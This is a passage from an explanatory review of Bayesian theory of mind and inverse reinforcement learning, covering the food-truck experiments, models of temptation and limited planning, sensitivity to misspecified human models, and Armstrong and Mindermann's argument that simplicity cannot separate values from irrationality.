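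The 73 scenarios also provide limited evidence about desires, because they fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Participants' desire ratings differed between types but hardly at all within them, so for desires the experiment effectively tests the model on seven patterns of behaviour. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relationship with the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.066, with a confidence interval that includes zero). This is more a weakness of the test than of the model, which predicted that desire ratings would vary less within types than belief ratings. For beliefs, the predictions for individual scenarios were still related to the ratings after controlling for type, with a partial correlation of 0.28.

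Overfitting is less of a concern, because in 2017 the researchers tested each model on scenarios it had not been fitted to, using 100,000 random splits. The full model had few parameters to fit besides beta. The motion heuristic had ten weights, yet it predicted the desire ratings less accurately. But because the researchers chose beta to match the ratings, it describes how reliably observers expect a student to choose, which may differ from how reliably students actually choose.

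The published ratings are also averages, as Ying and colleagues note. The average of 16 people's ratings can look like careful Bayesian reasoning even if few of them reasoned that way, for instance if some were sure that the student wanted Mexican food and others had no idea.

### Later tests

Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, replaced the student with a hungry bunny and the trucks with three fruits. The fruits fall from a tree and roll away, and only one stays in sight. In the crucial film, the bunny passes that fruit, looks behind a wall, sees a second fruit and goes back to the first. An observer who considers what the bunny expected to find should conclude that it likes the missing third fruit best.

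Adults were more likely than children to draw that conclusion, and most three- and four-year-olds named the fruit the bunny ended up with. Across all the films, a model that looks only at the outcome fitted the youngest children's answers better (0.90) than Bayesian theory of mind did (0.72). For the 54 adults, Bayesian theory of mind fitted best (0.94), but only slightly better than a model with desires and no beliefs (0.92). These two models differ mainly in the crucial film, so their scores are close when all three films are combined. The experiment supports the food-truck result with new participants, though three of its four authors had also run the original.

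Ying and colleagues tested whether the fit depends on researchers building the model by hand. In their system, a language model read the participants' instructions and wrote the planning model. The system's inferences correlated with the original food-truck ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. That is a good result for a model nobody had tailored to the task, but the ratings came from the same 16 people.

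The paper also reports new data from mazes in which a player collects keys to reach one of several gems. In one maze, participants thought the player was heading for gem B when each key opened only one door. Others saw the same movements but read that keys could be reused, and they thought gems A and B almost equally likely, because one key would now open both doors on the way to A. The system's answers shifted in the same way, which a rule of thumb based on motion alone couldn't reproduce, since the motion was identical. Across five versions of the task, the system's answers correlated with average human ratings at 0.74 to 0.79, about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half.

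Mazes and campuses are very simple settings. Chen and colleagues object that researchers normally decide in advance what the agent could have done and what the drawbacks of each action are, whereas in everyday life observers have to work this out. In their study of stories about people sharing food, a language model proposed the alternative actions. A standard inverse-planning model, which counts only reward and physical effort, failed almost entirely to capture how the two people's relationship changed what participants inferred. Adding social discomfort to the model raised its correlation with participants' judgements to about 0.99 on stories it had not been fitted to. That correlation is between averages over many stories, which smooths out the model's errors on single ones, and the researchers departed in some respects from their preregistered analysis. Still, the standard model's failure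 shows that its success with food trucks depended partly on a setting where walking was the only drawback.

All of these experiments rely on what participants say. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) looked at what they did in a game where they could explore for themselves or spend effort watching an expert. One model infers the expert's goals and compares the effort of watching with that of exploring. Its predictions of how much people watched correlated with their behaviour at 0.94 when the expert had one possible goal and 0.91 when there were three. When the targets were close by, people almost stopped watching, as the model predicted. So people seem to make such inferences when they are useful, even if no experimenter asks them to.

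### Rival accounts

Full inverse planning may require more calculation than observers can manage. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), people judged which of two doors a robot was about to open. Their answers were closer to those of a model that allowed for a bias about how predictable plans are than to those of full inverse planning. As the task became more complex, the fit of full inverse planning worsened, but the fit of the biased model did not. This suggests that full inverse planning's good fit in small worlds may not carry over to larger ones.

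Observers may also rely too heavily on what they know. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, point out that most support for Bayesian theory of mind comes from tasks that explicitly ask about mental states, and question whether typical models capture how people infer them. *Less Egocentric Biases in Unsolicited Theory of Mind*, a follow-up by Pöppel, Marsella and Kopp, reports less of this bias in a different kind of decision problem. The food-truck participants showed little sign of the bias, but the shading on the screen constantly reminded them what the student couldn't see, and people watching a real shopper have no such reminder.

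Other researchers doubt that observers need to simulate a mind for every social judgement. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* accepts that inverse planning had matched human judgements best, but argues that it often requires too much computation in real scenes. A model that needs less computation can classify two figures as friends or enemies from visual features such as their positions, speeds and contact. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* predicted that this visual model would fit activity in regions for social perception, and that inverse planning would fit activity in regions for thinking about minds. Instead, both models explained activity in both kinds of region. People may well use both methods, relying on the quick visual judgement when it is good enough.

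*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), which sets out another formal account, criticises Bayesian models for generally taking belief states as given. But it accepts that they are well suited to inferring beliefs and desires together, which the food-truck experiments tested.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The student who walks past the Korean truck is fictional. The researchers generated his routes by combining starting points with turns, so he has no real favourite food to check guesses against. Ying and colleagues say that tasks like this have no "ground-truth" answer, so they score their system on how closely its ratings resemble people's.

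*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* also uses an invented diner, but it judges answers by a different standard, the preference ranking that best explains the diner's route. In one scenario, the diner walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. The ranking that best explains this route puts Japanese food first. The paper's system gave that ranking a probability of 48.4 per cent, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when asked directly. This result shows that the system can follow the reasoning that Bayesian theory of mind prescribes, but not whether that reasoning would be right about a real diner.

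Suppose 100 people buy anchovies, 60 who like them and 40 who don't but are buying them for visitors. Observers who see only the purchases might all be 95 per cent sure that each buyer likes anchovies. A model that assigns the same probability matches the observers' judgements perfectly but is wrong about 40 of the buyers. It fully succeeds for a psychologist studying how observers think, but it is badly overconfident for an assistant choosing someone's food.

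Baker and colleagues distinguish between a model matching observers' judgements and those judgements being correct. People probably do plan efficiently when they move through space to reach food, so observers who assume this will often be right. In other settings, people may plan badly while observers still assume they plan well, and a model could match the observers' judgements because it shares their mistaken assumption. The researchers also suggest that experiments showing irrational choices seem striking because we expect people to be rational.

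Many tests of theory of mind do not address accuracy. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* points out that a test's designers usually decide by consensus which answer is correct. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* separates how readily people attribute mental states from how accurately they do it. For example, someone may constantly wonder what others are thinking but usually get it wrong.

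A few studies check inferences about a person against what that person says. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, participants learned how a real person had answered one question about their views, such as whether they believed in the superiority of their own gender. They then predicted that person's answer to another question and said how confident they were. This let the researchers measure participants' accuracy and whether they were more confident when they were right. According to the title, both improved with feedback. A design in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also scores people's guesses about a partner's beliefs against the positions the partner stated, to catch confident but wrong guesses.

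Human observers make many mistakes even on tests that have an answer key. *EgoToM* (2025) uses video from a camera wearer's point of view to test inferences about what the wearer believes. People answered about 70 per cent of these questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They did better at saying what the wearer would do next, although some clips may have shown the start of the action. A model that copied people's answers exactly would get about 30 per cent of the belief questions wrong.

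To test the accuracy of Bayesian theory of mind, researchers could ask real students which truck they hope to find, watch them go to lunch, and score the model and human observers against the students' answers. Those answers would be fairly trustworthy for lunch but less so for the question about gender. Someone who believes their own gender is superior may deny it, and an observer who correctly predicted the denial would still be wrong about the belief.

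## Modelling mistakes, temptation and limited planning

Systematic mistakes don't tend to cancel out like the random ones in softmax choice, which still leave a person picking the best option most often. Suppose Alice would rather have lunch at a vegetarian cafe than at a donut store, but she passes the donut store on her way and gives in to temptation on four days out of five. An observer who assumes softmax choice with beta at 1 will conclude that donuts are worth about 1.4 more to her than the cafe, because a person with that difference in value would pick the better option 80 per cent of the time.

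Watching Alice for longer makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the observer starts out undecided between this hypothesis and its mirror image, in which the cafe is worth 1.4 more. Each donut lunch then multiplies the odds in favour of donuts by 4, and each cafe lunch divides them by 4. After eight donut lunches and two at the cafe, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of donuts. Changing beta would not help, because the observer would still conclude that Alice prefers whichever option she picks more often, so the observer needs a model of why she gives in.

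### Preferences that change on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues, who gave the example of the reluctant smoker, built a model of this kind for people who may have false beliefs, give in to temptation, or both. It explains temptation by the way people discount later rewards. Under the exponential discounting used so far, every step of delay multiplies a reward by the same gamma. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for

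1/(1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. The value falls steeply at first and then levels off.

If k is 1 and delays are measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person offered $100 now will take it. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person prefers the $110 when both sums are a month away. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100. An exponential discounter never switches like this, because an extra day always reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion.

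A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour also depends on whether they foresee the switch. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts what their future self will choose. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated.

Suppose in the example that k is 1, a donut is worth 6, lunch at the cafe is worth 14, and walking takes no effort. One donut store is 3 steps from the start. Another is 4 steps from the start, on the shortest route to the cafe, and the cafe is 2 steps past it. A longer route of 7 steps reaches the cafe without going near either store.

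| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second donut store |
|---|---|---|
| First donut store | 6/4 = 1.50 | not on this route |
| Second donut store | 6/5 = 1.20 | 6 |
| Cafe by the short route | 14/7 = 2.00 | 14/3 = 4.67 |
| Cafe by the long route | 14/8 = 1.75 | not on this route |

Alice sets out for the cafe by the short route, expecting to walk past the donut store. When she reaches the store, she values a donut more than the cafe, so she goes in. Beth foresees that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth only 1.20 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the first donut store. If the cafe were worth more than 18, both women would take the short route and resist the donut.

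Alice's walk makes little sense to an observer who allows only for random slips. If she wanted donuts, she should have gone to the first store, and if she wanted the cafe, she should not have stopped. The observer has to conclude that she chooses very erratically.

### Inferring the weakness along with the taste

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five things: its beliefs p(s), its utilities U, its type Y, its discount rate k and its noise α, which plays the part of beta. The type says whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. The agent chooses by softmax, and the value of taking action a in state s at a delay of d is

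EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s',a',d+1)]

The first term is the immediate utility, discounted for the delay. The second is the expected value of everything that follows, where s' is the next state and a' is the action the agent expects to take there. The two types of agent differ only in how they predict a'. The naive agent uses a delay of d + 1, as if it would still be judging outcomes from today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0, because that is the delay it will use when it makes the choice.

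The observer then applies Bayes' rule to all five at once. Evans and colleagues spread the prior for each evenly over a limited range. They also let each restaurant give one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting up close.

The model infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth somewhat more to her than a donut, between 10.5 and 18 with the numbers above. She would have gone straight to the first donut store if the cafe were worth less, and walked past the second if it were worth more. A walk that ends in a donut store can therefore be evidence that she prefers the cafe.

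Beth's detour has another possible explanation if the observer doesn't know what she believes. Suppose her route leads towards a closed noodle shop. She may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the cafe. Under the model, this is plausible only if she liked noodles and was fairly sure the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her walk gives no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

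The researchers then checked whether people draw the same conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier trips that suggested the agent preferred the cafe, and they knew that the agent was well informed. They rated four explanations of one of the walks. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, above explanations such as wanting a change.

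In the second experiment, participants had no such background and explained a walk in their own words. Of the 31 who saw Alice's walk, some suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer donut store, some that the second store was better, and some that the temptation was too strong. The 40 who saw Beth's walk gave a similar range of explanations, including that the noodle shop was closed. Participants suggested false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked them higher, because temptation fits these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow band. The model reproduced much of the range of participants' explanations and agreed with them on the three most likely ones for each walk.

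The third experiment most directly tests the problem with counting choices. Participants saw the same agent make three trips, two ending at a donut store and one, by Beth's detour, at the cafe. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, and a higher probability if it started with a lower probability of erratic choice. A version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of the 50 participants, 54 per cent said the agent preferred the cafe.

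Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points either way, so the true share could be half or less. (If each of the 50 people gave one answer, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent margin of about 14 points.) The experiment doesn't establish that most people would name the cafe. It is evidence against the idea that people take whatever someone chooses most often to be what they value most, since a clear majority would then have said donuts. The closeness of 0.59 to 54 per cent means little, because the first is a degree of confidence and the second is a share of people. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent confident in the cafe and had named the option they thought likelier, they would all have named the cafe.

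The model also assumes that the agent's real preferences are the utilities before discounting, so it treats what Alice prefers when she sets out, rather than what she prefers at the door, as what she really values. Many people would agree, but this is the researchers' judgement, and her walk provides no evidence for it.

### The same temptation with different values

An observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to tell what they value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home has a reward of 0 at any stage. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1, so a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2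 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person, who does not foresee this change, joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. A third type, the resolute planner, sticks to the original plan and exercises.

They prove that in nearly every environment, different rewards can make a person who discounts hyperbolically behave exactly the same way, even though those rewards call for different behaviour from someone who discounts at another rate. We can construct such a case for the gym.

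| | Joining | Exercising | Afterwards | Exercising, once joined | The same without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | −1 | −16 | 30 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 14 |
| Second member | 1 | 14 | −30 | 14 − 30/2 = −1 | −16 |

The first member hates exercise but would be very glad later to have done it. The second likes being a member and enjoys exercise, but has a bad knee and would suffer afterwards. If both are naive, both join and then go home without exercising, and if they choose by softmax, they make mistakes equally often. A friend who urged them to exercise would help the first and harm the second. Most observers would guess that they were watching the first member, because of what they already know about gyms.

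### Plans that stop too soon

People also make mistakes because they cannot think everything through. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model someone who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their main example is a maze with keys and three coloured gems, like those in Ying and colleagues' study. Each key opens only one door, so a player who uses a key too early may never reach the gem they want.

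The simulated player starts by drawing a random search budget, which is the number of positions it will consider before it stops thinking. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely. It then explores possible routes, choosing which position s to consider next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where f(s) is the number of steps needed to reach s plus a rough guess at the distance from there to the gem. Here γ is the amount of randomness in the search and not a discount factor. When the budget runs out, the player walks to the last position it considered and plans again from there. If the rough guess ignores doors, the player can easily spend its only key on getting closer to a gem that it can no longer reach.

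The observer infers the player's goal from their moves with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every gem. Whenever the player moves, it extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the move, and replaces the least successful ones with copies of the better ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped, or revise a plan from the point where the plan stopped matching the player's moves.

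In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths, six of which involved backtracking or failure, and judged which gem the player wanted. The algorithm's probabilities correlated with their average judgements at 0.89. The correlation for a standard softmax model was only 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the paths in advance. Eight people is a very small sample, but the researchers also tested the algorithm's accuracy on games played by five people whose true goals were known. Three quarters of the way through each game, the algorithm's top guess was right 79 per cent of the time in the gem mazes, where chance was 33 per cent, and 73 per cent of the time in a game about spelling words with blocks, where chance was 20 per cent.

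*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends this model to cover three kinds of mistake a player may make: planning badly, making a false move, or briefly pursuing a garbled version of the goal. It then compares the extended model with softmax choice in more detail.

In one of the mazes, two doors block the way to the red gem, and a player who wants that gem has only one key. The player uses it on the first door and can then no longer reach the red gem. As soon as the first door opened, the 18 participants whose answers the researchers analysed were confident that the player wanted the red gem, and the extended model also gave red a high probability. The softmax model lowered its probability for red and raised its probability for yellow, the only gem the player could still reach.

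The softmax model goes wrong because its player knows the full consequences of every move. A player who knew them and wanted the red gem would almost never waste the key, so wasting it becomes evidence that the player didn't want the gem. With two options and beta at 1, a mistake that lowers utility by 1 has a probability of 0.27, but one that lowers it by 10 has a probability of less than 0.0001. This is reasonable if people can foresee how bad a mistake will be. When the harm lies beyond the point where they stopped planning, a disastrous mistake is as easy to make as a trivial one.

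The word game shows a different weakness of the softmax model. A player who is trying to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer" and later corrects them. The participants recognised the misspelling at once, but the model favoured "reap" because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does.

Overall, the extended model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 in the word game. But simpler models did slightly better on false moves in the mazes, and softmax choice did well on bad plans in the word game, where the player had to undo only a move or two. Softmax seems adequate for small mistakes that people quickly correct, but it fails when a mistake is serious or resembles the right answer.

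Participants could infer a person's goal despite a mistake, even without understanding the mistake. When asked afterwards, they said that something had gone wrong in 81 per cent of the flawed maze paths and 70 per cent of the flawed word games, but they correctly identified false moves only 20 per cent of the time.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right. Misspecification is a mismatch between the observer's model of a person and how the person really chooses, and researchers disagree about how much damage it does.

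Because nobody knows the true rewards of real people, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Alice's observer, likewise, would have done better to stay undecided than to reach odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of donuts. But an observer who assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often still did much better than one who assumed noise.

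A bias can even help an observer infer what someone values, but only if the observer models the bias accurately. In a driving simulation, a driver who looked only a few moments ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, and otherwise merged between two cars. A driver who looked further ahead merged regardless of his preferences. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which of four reward functions the driver had, while watching the most far-sighted one removed almost none.

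*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a better model of a person does not always lead to better inferences about their reward. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, it is possible to construct a person who differs very slightly from the observer's model but whose true reward is very far from the one the observer infers. This worst case is contrived, because the person has to behave oddly at exactly the actions the observer happens to see.

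Under a further condition, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c depends on how sharply the observed choices point to a single reward. Roughly, the condition is that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action more attractive again. For example, raising the value of chocolate should never make someone who prefers chocolate more likely to choose vanilla. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the largest possible error.

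Hong and colleagues also tested this on people. Ten players tried to land a simulated spacecraft, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and the "real" player was a program trained to imitate all ten people together.

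Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data, which is rarely true, and do not show how often their condition holds. They also prove that if several reward functions fit, a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inference.

For example, suppose Ben's real discount factor is 0.91, and he can either take the can home by way of the counter or walk straight out for a reward of 0. With the same rewards as before, the trip is worth −1 + 0.91 × 5 = 3.55. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.90 looks for rewards that make the trip worth 3.55 at that rate. Rewards of 899.05 for reaching the counter and −995 for going home fit, because 899.05 − 0.90 × 995 = 3.55. But at Ben's real rate they make the trip worth 899.05 − 0.91 × 995 = −6.40, which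 is less than 0, so an assistant that relied on them would steer him out of the shop without his fish.

Skalse and Abate prove that something like this can happen in any environment where actions make a difference, however small the error in the discount factor. The inferred rewards can be almost unrelated to the true ones. A small error about the results of actions has the same effect, because the observer can shift reward between possible results, as with the unlabelled tins. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms both findings for the three standard models of choice. An error in beta is less serious, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that if someone really does choose by softmax, misjudging beta leaves the ranking of their options intact.

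These theorems concern the worst case, and the rewards in Ben's example are absurd. If the observer's prior rules out any reward below −20 or above 20, the same error in the discount factor can change the value of the trip by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, as long as the true rewards are still allowed. Their theorems are most worrying for a system that can choose any rewards that fit. For an observer with sensible priors and a simple problem, the findings of Hong and colleagues are probably a better guide.

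But real errors will usually be larger than 0.01. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and different people have different weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, without assumptions about a person's weaknesses or values, looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour is not enough to separate the two.

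## Why data and simplicity cannot separate values from irrationality

An observer can allow for people's mistakes only by assuming something about which mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without any such assumption, an observer could infer nothing about a person's values from their behaviour.

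They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. Together, the two produce the person's policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = policy

The observer has to infer the planner and the reward function from the policy. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer can then predict everything the person will ever do, so watching for longer would provide no new information.

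### Any values fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be a planner that produces the person's policy whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) is that policy for any reward function R, so p and R together fit everything the person does.

Ben might therefore buy fish every week because he wants only cutlery and is bad enough at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it relies on a planner that nobody would attribute to a real person. But an observer who rejects that planner is making an assumption about planners that can't be inferred from the policy. They compare this to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra premises.

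The ambiguities in rewards described earlier, such as potential shaping, arise even when the observer knows how the person plans. Watching the person in new environments can reduce some of them, but it can't separate values from irrationality, because a planner that ignores the reward function can also fit the person's behaviour in those environments.

A second result is that, whatever an assistant does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Regret is the difference between the reward the assistant achieves for someone and the most it could have achieved.

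To see why, suppose that rewards can be anything from −1 to 1, so that if R is possible, −R is too. Let "best" and "worst" be the highest and lowest totals that any course of action could achieve under R, and let x be the total that the assistant achieves. If R is true, its regret is best − x. If −R is true, every total changes sign and its regret is x − worst. Adding the two gives

(best − x) + (x − worst) = best − worst

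so at least one of them is half of best − worst or more. The bound follows from choosing the R for which best and worst are furthest apart.

Suppose that Ben values anchovies at 1 and tuna at −1, or the reverse, and an assistant has to hand him a can. Handing him the wrong one gives a regret of 2, while tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case. The theorem implies that, without assumptions about how Ben plans, no method can guarantee less than that, even if the assistant knows everything he will ever do.

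A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) points out in a published review of the paper that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound for agents with a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer considers the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

### Four bad explanations of Ben's shopping

Suppose Ben takes the tuna when the labels are clear but the anchovies when the two cans look alike. The sensible explanation is that he wants tuna and confuses similar cans. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other, "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy, including Ben's.

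One explanation combines a reward of zero for everything with an indifferent planner, which produces Ben's behavior no matter what the reward function is. On this explanation, Ben has no desires and shops by reflex.

Another explanation uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 for whatever Ben does in each situation and 0 for anything else. On this explanation he never makes a mistake, because picking up the wrong can was what he wanted to do.

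The third pair reverses both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Ben does and 0 for anything else. In this interpretation, Ben hates everything he does and does it because he hates it.

We can negate the sensible explanation as well. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. The two minus signs cancel, so

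−p(−R) = p(R)

On this explanation Ben detests tuna and, except when he confuses two cans, skilfully gets hold of what he detests.

The table shows which can an assistant would hand Ben if it accepted each explanation.

| Explanation | Reward | If the labels are clear | If the cans look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tuna, confuses similar cans | Tuna 1, anchovies 0 | Tuna | Tuna |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
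| Greedy planner | 1 for whatever he does | Tuna | Anchovies |
| Double negative of the greedy pair | −1 for whatever he does | Anchovies | Tuna |
| Negated sensible explanation | Tuna −1, anchovies 0 | Anchovies | Anchovies |

All five explanations predict exactly the same purchases. But the indifferent planner gives the assistant no reason to do anything, and each of the other four implies a different choice of cans.

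### Why simplicity does not help

The bad explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann count something as simpler if a shorter computer program can output a description of it. The length of the shortest such program is called its Kolmogorov complexity, written K.

By this measure the degenerate pairs are very simple. Take any pair that fits Ben, along with the program that describes it. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns this into a program for his policy. Adding a few more instructions, such as "do this whatever the reward" and "the reward is always zero", turns that into a program for a degenerate pair. So if c is the length of the added instructions,

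K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

If the simplest pair took a million bits to describe and c were 50, a degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,050 bits. Negating an explanation also adds only a couple of minus signs to its description.

This depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the true account of Ben and everything else takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if c is small, so that simple steps like adding a minus sign have short programs. They leave how small to the reader's intuition and note that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language.

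Even a small c could matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. But whether a minus sign takes ten bits or none depends on details of the language, and those details are not evidence about whether Ben likes tuna.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs counts against the greedy planner, which has to check every available action to find the one with a reward, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

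So far, this shows only that simplicity fails to exclude the bad explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that simplicity favours the bad explanations because the true one is considerably more complex.

Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to include facts about error that are not in the policy. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines someone bidding for milk chocolate described as "sweet" and dark chocolate described as "sour". Suppose the milk chocolate gets the higher bid. The bidder may prefer milk chocolate, or may prefer dark chocolate but be put off by the word "sour". An explanation that settles which is true must include information that is not in the bids.

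Explaining real people's behaviour would require a great many such facts. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that scholars have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

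These are good reasons to think the true explanation is complex, but the conjecture is that it is more complex than its rivals. The shortest program that reproduces Ben's behaviour might store his tastes and apply his habits to them, since his brain may do something similar. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as any other. Favouring simplicity would not lead an assistant towards the wrong values, but it would still barely help to separate the sensible explanation from its negation.

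Some theorists accept that the simplest account of people contains no reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people act by completing patterns they have learned from their society. It favours this account by Occam's razor, because theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for each context, while pattern completion is a single mechanism. The account resembles the indifferent planner with zero reward, though it explains much more about where behaviour comes from. Even if the account is right, an assistant would still need another way to decide what would help Ben.

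One objection is that the argument proves too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law stating that exactly those events happen, yet physicists manage to reject such laws. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, replies that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, whereas sets of preferences with identical predictions are not. That seems right if we only want predictions from physics. But physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and for that they too need more than a short theory that fits the events.

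### What Bayesian theory of mind assumes

The earlier calculation of what Ben wanted set beta at 2, so the observer never considered any of the bad explanations. With beta at −2, Ben would tend to choose what he believes is worse for him. Someone with a beta of 2 who values tuna at 1 and anchovies at 0 takes the tuna with probability 0.881, and so does someone with a beta of −2 who values tuna at −1 and anchovies at 0.

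Suppose the observer had thought that beta was equally likely to be 2 or −2. Wanting anchovies and choosing well would predict the same purchases as wanting tuna and choosing perversely, so the probability that Ben wants anchovies would stay at 0.30 however many cans he took. If the observer thought there was only a one in a hundred chance that Ben was perverse, that probability could rise with enough cans, but only to about 0.98. Everything the observer learned about Ben's desire depended on assuming that he isn't perverse.

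The calculation excluded the other bad explanations in the same way. The indifferent planner was missing because the model contained no planner that copies Ben. The greedy pair and its double negative were missing because they need a reward that depends on whether the cans look alike, and the observer considered only rewards for the fish. Similarly, the rewards in the food-truck model come from eating at particular trucks, not from whatever steps the student takes.

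Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative. They concern what counts as a value or an error, and observed behaviour cannot establish them. Few people would object to the assumption that Ben isn't perverse, but it isn't enough to determine whether the chocolate bidder dislikes dark chocolate or the word "sour". To separate tastes from errors in such cases, an observer needs assumptions that are more debatable, such as Evans and colleagues' assumption that what Alice prefers when she sets out is what she really values.

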